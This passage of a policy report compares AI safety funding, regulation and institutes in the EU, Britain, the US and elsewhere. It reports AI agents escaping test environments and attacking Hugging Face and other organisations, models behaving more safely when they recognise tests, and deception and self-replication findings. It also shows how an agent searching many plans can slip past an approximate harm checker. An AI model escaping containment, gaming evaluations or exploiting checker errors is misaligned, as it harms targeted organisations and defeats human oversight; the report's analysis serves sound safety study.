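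The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and must reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply in another way. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

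*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the code's four systemic risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Loss of control is the closest to alignment. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, count the code and a Californian law among several recent legal frameworks that address loss of control.

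The code also requires a company to name the people who own each risk, support and monitor the safety work, oversee it, and check independently that it is effective. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that these people must also get enough staff, money, information and computing power.

Critics say the companies had too much influence over the code. Two campaign groups found that nearly half the organisations invited to workshops for model developers were American companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The Commission replied that everyone had the same opportunity to take part.

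The code may affect research most through its rules on outside evaluators, whom developers of these models are generally expected to use. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, is developing a system to score evaluators' qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Depending on the details, this could determine whether Apollo may evaluate Anthropic's models if one of Apollo's investors also owns Anthropic shares.

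### The first four months of enforcement

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). AISI has none of these powers. However, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported a few days earlier that the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff.

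The AI Office also has duties that AISI does not. Since 2 December, for example, it has helped national authorities enforce a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

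Most of the Commission's attention then turned to AI agents that had escaped from tests. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed attacks by its own agents on three organisations. On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, discussed the incidents with the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the AI Office. The European Commission (2025) had advertised for 60 panel members, and one of those it appointed was Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report.

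The panel helped write further questions to the two companies. The questions covered every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent specific questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In her view, the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

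Any law that relies on reporting has a weakness, because a company can report only the incidents it detects. A developer with poor monitoring may therefore report fewer than a careful one. How to monitor AI agents is still an unsolved research problem, and a legal duty to report gives companies a reason to fund work on it.

By early December the Commission had not fined either company or announced a formal case. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Any case could add to tensions with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

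### Does the law cover a model that is still in testing?

The agents escaped during tests, and some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) both describe this as a dispute over what the law covers. The Act exempts some research, partly so that scientists can study dangerous behaviour in a laboratory without first meeting product rules.

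A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico suggests that this broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

If the rules apply only once a model has escaped, as the official's reading implies, they cannot require the company to build a secure test environment beforehand. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. This interpretation would make the law more useful, because alignment problems may appear long before a model is for sale, but it would also narrow the research exemption.

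The AI Office is also considering evaluators who work inside AI companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes them as outsiders with employee-like access to internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. At a workshop in January 2027, the Commission will discuss what access they need, who should judge their qualifications and when a company may delete material from their reports. METR and Apollo already do such work under contracts with the companies. If EU rules recognised this work, the companies would have less freedom to set its terms.

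### The evaluations that the AI Office has bought

The AI Office had few evaluators of its own, so it offered €9.08 million in contracts for outside help. It divided the work into six lots, one for each of the code's four risks, one for "sociotechnical" risks, and one for software to test AI agents. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* gives the amounts for three lots, with €1.8 million each for weapons and loss of control and €2 million for cyberattacks. If the loss-of-control contract lasts three years, as the weapons one does, it provides about €600,000 a year, enough for a small team.

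For each of the five risks, the contractors first work out with the AI Office how the harm could happen and what level of risk would be unacceptable. They then write tests and a standard procedure for using them. The European Commission's tender notice, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, calls for new tests that are "private to the Commission". This matters because the Tübingen groups found that models may behave more safely in tests if they have learned how such tests work. But other researchers cannot check a private test for mistakes, and developers may dispute results they cannot reproduce.

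FAR.AI, an American nonprofit, leads the weapons contract with SecureBio and SaferAI, and GovAI is one of the subcontractors, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). SecureBio already had an American government contract for similar tests (SecureBio, 2026). Technopolis Group, a consultancy, won work on sociotechnical risks. Through its AI law, the EU therefore also funds research in America and Britain. Specialists who work for several governments can reuse their methods, but the AI Office might struggle to replace them if they left.

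*Your AI safety org could get EU funding* says that safety organisations miss such opportunities. Many are young and have always relied on philanthropists, who ask for much less paperwork. The tender shows that specialised safety groups can get EU money, but the money pays for tests the regulator needs. A group with a new idea for training models to be honest would have to find funding elsewhere.

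### Grants for "trustworthy AI"

In January 2026 the Commission announced a €307.3 million call under Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. The call is worth about 34 times as much as the safety tender. According to The Next Web's *Europe’s €307 million AI funding call*, it covers trustworthy AI, data services, robotics, quantum technology, photonics (technology that uses light) and Europe's "open strategic autonomy". A team building a warehouse robot or an optical chip might therefore win a share, so the total is a poor measure of spending on safety.

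Even the money for trustworthy AI mostly funds work other than alignment. EU officials generally use the term for AI that is lawful, reliable, fair, secure and open to human supervision. A bank's loan software is untrustworthy in this sense if it rejects qualified applicants from poor districts. An alignment researcher would be more interested in whether a capable model would deceive the bank to reach a goal it learned in training.

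The wording of a funding call affects what research applicants can propose. In an earlier call, in 2024, the European Commission invited proposals for facilities to test AI. The Commission wanted tools to help national authorities with "ex-post verification" of whether AI systems "placed on the market" met the AI Act's requirements. An applicant could propose a better way to check the bank's software, but would have struggled to include a study of why models learn to deceive. AISI's Alignment Project, by contrast, sought research on preventing such behaviour in future systems.

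The European Research Council (ERC) funds individual researchers, who propose their own questions and compete on scientific quality. A Starting Grant, for people early in their careers, is normally worth up to €1.5 million, about as much as three average Alignment Project grants. It lasts five years, long enough to supervise a doctoral student from start to finish. The Future of Humanity Institute received €2 million from the ERC, so unusual work on AI risk can win funding. However, applicants need a strong publication record and a university or institute willing to host the grant, and alignment proposals compete with every other subject in the field.

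### RAISE and a "CERN for AI"

The Commission has also proposed the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which would give scientists access to computing power, data and funding for AI. The Commission launched a pilot in November 2025. RAISE has two parts, one meant to improve AI itself and the other to help sciences such as medicine use it. It could therefore fund a lot of AI research without doing much for alignment.

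The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants RAISE to become the research arm of a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It argues in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy* that Europe's good researchers are scattered, while frontier research requires many of them in one place with a lot of computing power. A central hub would develop general-purpose models and study how to make them reliable and safe. Programme directors would fund other teams around Europe, much as ARIA's do in Britain. The hub would be independent of the Commission so that it could pay competitive salaries and hire quickly.

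Such a hub appeals to safety researchers because they could study a large model throughout its training, change how it was trained and publish the results without a company's permission. They could also restrict work that might help attackers, which is difficult in an ordinary university department.

The think tank adds that other industries spend 50 to 90 per cent of their research budgets on safety, while AI companies spend about 2 per cent. The gap may be real, but the figures do not establish its size because they depend on what counts as safety. For example, a drug trial tests both whether a medicine is safe and whether it works, and training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

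The proposed hub also raises practical doubts. ELLIS's founders asked for well-funded intergovernmental laboratories in 2018 and got an association of existing groups, partly because governments did not pay for anything larger. AI companies build their own computers and would compete for the hub's staff, whereas no company wants to build the accelerator that particle physicists share. A hub with permanent staff could also draw talent away from weaker regions, which Holger Hoos wanted to avoid in his own plan for a CERN-like centre.

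A more fundamental objection is that building a powerful model to study its safety adds another competitor. If the European model fell behind American ones, politicians might press the hub to spend its computing power on catching up. The think tank wants safety to get a substantial share of the early resources, but it says most of the work could move to applications later.

The EU has already decided to support a large model. EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, won a competition to build an open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages, according to Digital Watch's *EU selects EUROPA consortium to build multilingual frontier AI model*. If every token uses all the parameters, the model would pass the AI Act's threshold after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens, less than a third of the number Meta used for its Llama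 3 models in 2024. The EU would then have to enforce its strictest rules on a model it had sponsored. Because the model would be open-source, researchers could examine its internals, but other people could use the same access to try to remove its safeguards.

### Institutes in Canada, Asia and Australia

Several governments followed Britain in founding AI safety institutes, usually with much less money. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* compared the first ones in 2024. It argued that the EU's AI Office was not really a safety institute, because it alone had regulatory powers and had not appointed a chief scientist or a head of AI safety more than 100 days after its launch. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser. The think tank suggested leaving risk assessment to a separate scientific body, possibly the CERN for AI.

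Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute, which opened in November 2024. The average of C$10 million a year is less than a tenth of AISI's estimated budget. The institute directs much of its research through existing Canadian organisations. It is a partner in AISI's Alignment Project, in which Canadian money pays for four researchers in Alberta and Toronto.

Singapore gave the job to its Digital Trust Centre, which had received S$50 million (about US$37 million) in 2022. The Centre for Future Generations reported that by 2024 Singapore had already attacked a frontier model to find its weaknesses, while the EU was still setting up. In 2025 Singapore brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere, who agreed on research priorities for AI safety.

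Japan placed its institute inside an existing government technology agency in February 2024. The think tank described the institute's funding as unclear. Its early publications included guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems. The guides can help an ordinary company test a chatbot, but they are not research on frontier models.

South Korea opened an institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory, and planned for about 30 staff. It has joined other countries' institutes in testing AI agents. In late 2025, Australia announced A$29.9 million for an institute to open in early 2026.

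Budgets of this size cover testing methods and some academic grants, but not training large models. That may be a sensible choice for small countries. Ten institutes repeating AISI's cyber tests would learn little more than one would, but Singapore can add new findings by testing models in Malay or Mandarin.

### China's association and its laboratories

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The association is a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies, so its members employ most of the people who do its work. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments that covered testing their models.

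The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, produced one of the most detailed Chinese studies in 2025. The study evaluated models from several countries for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a "red line", which marked intolerable risk. Most crossed the "yellow line", an early warning, for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication.

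AISI and Apollo study much the same dangers, so Chinese and Western researchers could compare methods even if their governments shared little else. The results still depend on where the laboratory set its red lines, since a model below its line for self-replication might cross a stricter one.

### LawZero and the Scientist AI

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build AI systems that do not act on goals of their own. Philanthropic donors, including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, gave it about $30 million in initial funding.

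A paper by Bengio and others from earlier that year, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describes the design, which they call a Scientist AI. One part, the world model, proposes theories that could explain the available data. It gives each theory a probability that depends on how plausible the theory was beforehand and how well it predicts the data:

P(theory given the data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data if the theory is true)

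The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the probabilities must add up to 1. The other part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories. It can therefore check an action that a separate AI agent has proposed:

P(harm) = sum over all theories of P(theory given the data) × P(harm if the theory is true)

Suppose a hospital's AI agent wants to order a drug. In this invented example, 2 per cent of patients are allergic, and the drug seriously harms half of them but only 0.1 per cent of other patients. The chance of harm is:

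0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.011

If the hospital blocks actions with more than a 5 per cent chance of harm, this order goes through. But suppose the patient's record mentions a rash after an earlier dose. Allergic patients get a rash 90 per cent of the time and others 5 per cent, so the probability of an allergy is now:

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.27

The chance of harm rises to more than 13 per cent, so the checker blocks the order. "No allergy" is still the more likely theory. A checker that used only that theory would have put the risk at 0.1 per cent and let the order through.

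The system described in the 2025 paper was still a plan. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and other colleagues had proved limits on the chance of harm for an idealised checker and tested the idea on a small simulated problem. A hospital case might involve two relevant theories, but a system that advises on the whole world would have to consider far too many to list. LawZero therefore wants to train neural networks to approximate the calculation.

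The main doubt is whether the approximation would be good enough when a capable agent is looking for a way past it. Suppose the network wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 10,000. If an agent tries 10,000 dangerous plans and the errors are independent, its chance of getting at least one approved is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63 per cent

Any search for plans that pass the check will tend to find the checker's mistakes, even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat. LawZero could lower the limit or restrict how many plans the agent may try, but either change would make the agent less useful.

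People must also decide what counts as harm, a problem ARIA's researchers face when they write safety specifications. A system without goals can still become part of one that has them if somebody repeatedly asks it which action would achieve a goal and then takes that action. LawZero would need to control how people use the Scientist AI as well as how it works.

### Where these bodies work together

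Governments agreed to form an international network of safety institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its members include Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Australia and the United States, but not China. The AI Office leads the EU's part in it, according to Real Instituto Elcano's *Risk without borders*. In December 2025 the network removed "safety" from its name, as AISI had done ten months earlier, and it now describes its focus as measurement, evaluation and science.

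Its most useful work has been joint testing. In one exercise, members tested models in ten languages and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, which a company testing only in English could miss. In a 2025 exercise, they tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Running the same tests in several countries also shows how much the results depend on settings and graders, which matters if regulators are to accept each other's findings.

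More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report reviews existing research and warns that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

AISI provides the report's secretariat. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *International Resource* (2025) explains that the department needed an outside organisation to recruit and pay the specialists who would write the second edition. Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, had helped to deliver the earlier versions. The department later valued the contract at £720,000, less than two average Alignment Project grants.

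Bengio chairs the report, founded LawZero and sits on the EU's scientific panel. This overlap makes it easier for the bodies to share knowledge, but it also makes their views less independent of one another than they might appear. The report has many contributors, which limits his influence on its findings. It does not recommend particular policies, so governments with very different laws can use the same evidence.

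## How money and priorities differ from those in the United States

The British government spends several times as much on AISI as the American government does on its equivalent. But American donors give far more than either government. AI companies may spend more still, but they do not publish the figures.

### The American federal centre

AISI's American counterpart has had three names. It opened in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). Officials said the name reflected a new focus on innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and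 Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order of 29 September 2026 had made "super intelligence" the official term, according to RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The National (2026) reported that NIST's AI Safety Consortium also dropped "safety" from its name in 2026.

CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. AISI's budget for 2025/26 was £66 million, according to its parent ministry, DSIT. That is about $88 million at $1.34 to the pound.

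Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's budget at almost six times that of the American centre, compared with eight times in the Associated Press (2026). Transformer's figure includes a $10 million federal loan that the American centre is spending over two years, which raises the centre's total for this year to about $15 million.

AISI can also plan further ahead. The government promised it £240 million in 2025, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and added more in the October 2026 Budget. The £240 million alone is enough for more than three and a half years at the present rate. Congressman Jay Obernolte has sponsored a bill to make the American centre permanent, with $20 million a year. He thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million, more than AISI gets now, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount.

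The federal government also funds safety research outside the centre's budget. For example, DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers American universities about $1.5 million per project for a year's work on subjects including interpretability (the study of how models work internally), control and robustness.

The two institutes also have different jobs. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It looks for hidden malicious behaviour mainly in the systems of America's adversaries, and alignment research is not among its listed tasks. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so it might have to oppose a British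 law that made testing compulsory, even though it is AISI's closest partner.

The centre has problems that more money would not solve. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer also reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, although the centre's website has one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month.

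### American donors and nonprofits

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it said it expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, about 11 times AISI's yearly budget. In August 2026 it committed slightly more than in all of 2025. Some of these commitments cover several years, so researchers can spend less than the committed total in 2026.

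Manifund, a website where people apply publicly for grants, estimates how much 13 funders give in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The estimates add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals are rough because some funders give to each other and several figures are guesses. For instance, Manifund expects $250 million in 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, but by November the foundation had not published a list of these grants.

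The funders also overlap more than they appear to. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $63 million in grants in its main round of 2026, up from $34 million in 2025. Jaan Tallinn used to pay for all of the fund's grants, but Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's main donors, is now covering nearly half of the round.

Much of the money goes to American nonprofits. Redwood Research, which helped develop AI control, is to receive more than $70 million from Coefficient Giving over two years, which is about as much each year as the Alignment Project's whole £27 million. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is to get $68 million over three years. FAR.AI, which leads the EU's weapons contract, obtained commitments of over $30 million from several funders in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). METR, the other well-known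 American evaluator, now has people working inside Anthropic.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million (about £119 million), went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who is known for his work on debate. The British government added almost exactly the same amount to AISI's funding in its October Budget.

Europe has large donors too. Macroscopic, the Swiss funder, plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, though some of this will go to animal welfare and other causes. The Astralis Foundation, a British nonprofit with a Swedish sister foundation, hopes to raise about the same amount for safety work in Europe and Asia. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million over three to seven years through his Berlin foundation, Global Technology Risk (GTR). Together, these three might provide a fifth as much as Coefficient Giving.

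### Yearly spending compared

The table gives the latest yearly figures for 2025 or 2026. An asterisk marks an estimate, a plan or an average over several years.

| | Government | Philanthropy, by location of donor | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AISI: £66m. ARIA's Safeguarded AI: about £15m* | Astralis: about $100m*, partly for work abroad | Google DeepMind: unpublished. Nvidia: computing worth $50m* |
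| European Union | AI Office's safety contracts: about €3m*. Research grants: no separate figure | GTR: €7m to €17m*. Hector Foundation: about €2.5m* | Unpublished |
| United States | Federal centre: $10m, or about $15m with its loan. Research grants: no separate figure | Coefficient Giving: over $1bn*, partly for work abroad | Unpublished |

The ARIA figure is £59 million divided over about four years. The AI Office figure is based on the assumption that all its contracts last three years, as the weapons contract does. In October 2026, Nvidia promised $250 million worth of computing over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The Hector Foundation gives the ELLIS Institute Tübingen an average of €10 million a year, and the table includes a quarter of that because three of the institute's twelve groups work mainly on safety.

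The rows do not show how much researchers in each place receive, because some funders support work in other countries. For example, Coefficient Giving pays for LISA's office in London, and AISI's Alignment Project funds professors at Stanford, Yale and MIT.

The largest gap in the table is the companies' own spending on safety. To publish a figure, they would have to decide what counts as safety, and Google DeepMind would also have to separate its London staff from its Californian staff. Their published gifts to outsiders have been small by comparison. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up an AI Safety Fund with just over $10 million. One round of grants gave over $5 million to 11 recipients, including two in London, Apollo Research and Faculty AI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

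### Counting people and papers

An informal 2025 estimate put the number of people working full time on technical AI safety at about 600 worldwide, with another 500 in policy and other non-technical work. It relied on the staff pages of known safety organisations and some guesswork, so it probably missed many academics. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Neither estimate gives a breakdown by country, and no reliable one seems to exist. Transformer reports that the UK government's AISI has more than three times as many staff as its American counterpart.

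The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University trained a machine-learning model to identify AI safety articles in a very large database. It found about 30,000 from 2017 to 2022, according to the observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*. Forty per cent had American authors, 19 per cent European and 12 per cent Chinese. Among the most cited 10 per cent, 58 per cent had American authors and 15 per cent European.

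These shares mean more when set against each region's share of all AI research, which the observatory gives in *The state of global AI research* as 18 per cent for America, 17 for Europe and 25 for China. Dividing one by the other shows how far each region specialised in safety:

- United States: 40 / 18 = 2.2
- Europe: 19 / 17 = 1.1
- China: 12 / 25 = 0.5

A result of 1 means a region published as much on safety as expected from its total output. European researchers were therefore close to average in this period, while Americans published about twice as much on safety as expected.

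The Emerging Technology Observatory's figures for 2019 to 2024 include 11,829 AI safety articles with American authors, 6,772 with Chinese authors, 2,588 with German authors and 2,471 with British authors. Britain has about a fifth of America's population and produced about a fifth as many articles, both overall and among the most cited.

The American share in the new figures is 21 per cent, down from 40 per cent for 2017 to 2022 and 30 per cent in the intervening edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*. This does not show that Americans have lost ground, because the database or the classification has probably changed. Forty per cent of the 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022 is about 12,000, slightly more than the new total, even though the new period replaces two years of low output with two of high output. It is therefore safer to compare countries within an edition than across editions.

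The observatory also defines safety very broadly, and its research clusters include data poisoning, gender bias and fairness. A study of whether loan software treats women fairly therefore counts as much as a study of whether a model schemes. The count excludes articles without an English title and abstract, and the classifier makes mistakes.

### Does Europe leave alignment to the Americans?

People often say that Europeans study robustness, rights and legal compliance, while Americans study the alignment of frontier models. This fairly describes what the European Union funds, from the ELSA project to the AI Office's tests. It also fits American donors, who spend heavily on groups such as Redwood.

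The description does not fit Britain, where AISI works on the theory of debate, Apollo studies scheming, and Google DeepMind has a large alignment team in London. The Continent also has exceptions, such as the groups in Tübingen that study evaluation awareness.

The Georgetown data on AI safety articles, which include a great deal of work on robustness and fairness, suggest that Americans work on these subjects too and that Europeans do not specialise in them. From 2017 to 2022, about twice as many of the articles had American authors as European ones, and the European share was only slightly higher than Europe's share of all AI research. The American government's own centre, meanwhile, concentrates on weapons and cyberattacks.

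Timing may explain part of the reputation. Around 2020, when Continental groups were building AutoAttack and similar tools, much of the field was also working on adversarial robustness, then the largest safety topic at the leading machine-learning conferences. Interpretability overtook it in 2023. American donors and companies later funded a great deal of alignment research, while the European Union's calls for proposals mostly did not.

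### Models and computing power

Access to models and computers is the most obvious explanation for the remaining differences. *AI power play*, by Batista Cabanas and Heinz, reports that the United States has 17 times as much AI supercomputing capacity as Europe and has produced 40 foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks), compared with Europe's three. A researcher studying how deception develops during frontier model training will usually need a job or a collaborator at one of a few American-owned laboratories.

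But most American researchers have the same problem. Neither a doctoral student at Stanford nor one in Tübingen can inspect the weights of Claude or GPT-6, and the typical American academic has only a handful of processors. The gap in access is therefore wider between the AI laboratories and everyone else than between America and Europe.

The American government can nevertheless treat foreigners differently, as it did in September 2026 when it asked companies to withhold new models from British testers. Nvidia's gift will let British researchers run larger experiments on models they already have, but they will still need permission to study others.

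Computing power explains little about theoretical work. Debate theory, for example, needs hardly any computing power, but AISI still had to pay computer scientists to get them interested in the theory.

### Pay and migration

The top salary AISI advertised in 2025 was worth about $194,000. A year later, the company that organises the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants was offering engineers remote jobs at $250,000 to $350,000. AISI therefore has to compete with well-paid charitable work as well as with the laboratories. Coefficient Giving is encouraging the groups it funds to request money for higher salaries, which may widen the gap.

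Low government pay is a problem in the United States too. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. AISI has nevertheless hired more than three times as many people as the American centre. A European government can build a strong team if it has enough money and some freedom over salaries.

The evidence on migration covers AI specialists in general, and there are no comparable figures for safety researchers. Batista Cabanas and Heinz report that the European Union has about 30 per cent more AI professionals per head than the United States, but that a third of AI specialists from outside the United States move there. Three out of four Europeans who do AI doctorates at American universities stay for at least five years. They attribute the losses to better funding, clearer careers and lighter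 regulation in the United States. Safety researchers may behave differently, because some care more about a particular problem than about pay.

Organisations move as well. BlueDot Impact, one of LISA's first tenants in London, moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. It has raised $71 million and is building a campus there for more than 200 people. Apollo has also opened an office in the city. Americans already provided much of the money for London's safety groups, so an organisation can move to California without finding new donors.

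### How long a grant takes

Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It made the decision 12 days after the first conversation, and its typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. By contrast, AISI's Alignment Project took more than six months from launch to its first awards, even though AISI designed it to attract people quickly.

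Differences in how quickly funders decide partly reflect the type of funding. A funder that relies on its own staff's judgement can be quick in the United States or Europe. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose outside evaluators compare applications in rounds, closed its main round on 22 April 2026 and published its recommendations on 30 September, more than five months later. The chief executive of the company that runs the process acknowledged delays. Schmidt Sciences, an American foundation, had announced no winners by November for two calls it had planned to decide in the summer. In Germany, by contrast, Beckers's fund aims to reply to applicants within 21 days.

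Grants that take longer to award can also last longer. A European Research Council grant normally runs for five years, and the Hector Foundation's agreement runs for ten. Redwood's new grant covers two years, Epoch's three, and an AI Forge award one. A long grant is better for attempting a difficult proof, and one awarded quickly for testing a new model.

Differences in timing can therefore explain why so much work on the newest models depends on philanthropy. The European Union's long grants would benefit alignment research but seldom go to it, which has more to do with how officials write the calls for proposals than with timing.

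### Law

The AI Act has made compliance work a source of income for European researchers. The AI Office buys tests to enforce the Act, and some EU grants pay for compliance tools, so a researcher who needs a grant may reasonably choose a topic related to compliance.

AI2 and AutoAttack appeared years before the EU AI Act came into force, so the Act cannot explain how the Continental emphasis on robustness began. The Act also covers developers losing control of their AI systems, so regulators need alignment research to enforce it properly. Britain has no comparable law but funds alignment more directly than the European Union does.

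The Act also applies to models that American companies sell in the European Union. In the United States, these companies face a looser arrangement under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which their leaders signed in September 2026. It commits them to monitoring their models' alignment and using an independent auditor, but does not set standards for either. If the companies keep to it, they may still create an American market for auditors similar to the one the European Union is trying to create by law.

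### Independence and relevance

A researcher in Prague or Tübingen is less likely than one in San Francisco to have a flatmate or former colleague at the company they are studying, or to work there next. Europeans might therefore find it easier to question assumptions that the companies share. The argument that AI poses a risk of gradual disempowerment, for instance, came from a team led from Prague and does not depend on any frontier model misbehaving.

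But distance from the companies does not guarantee financial independence. Apollo received money from the companies' AI Safety Fund to build monitors for scheming, OpenAI provided a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding, and Nvidia, which profits from AI sales, is supplying British researchers with computers. Funders can guard against conflicts of interest wherever they are based. Astralis refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient Giving now normally donates the shares from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it does not profit from companies its policy grants may affect.

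The evidence that distance from the United States makes research less relevant is also mixed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both listed several weaknesses that AISI, which is based in London, had found. According to Transformer, neither card listed any from the American government's centre, although that centre also tests frontier models and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work at OpenAI.

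The disadvantage is greater for researchers without AISI's access. The Tübingen groups, for example, cannot assume that frontier models behave like the open-weight ones they study. By contrast, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That was an independent inquiry into one of the year's most important incidents, and outsiders could not have done it properly without OpenAI's records.

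Researchers' independence therefore depends mainly on who pays them and what their contracts let them publish. What the companies show them mainly determines how relevant their work is. Nationality matters most when a government intervenes, as the US government did in September.
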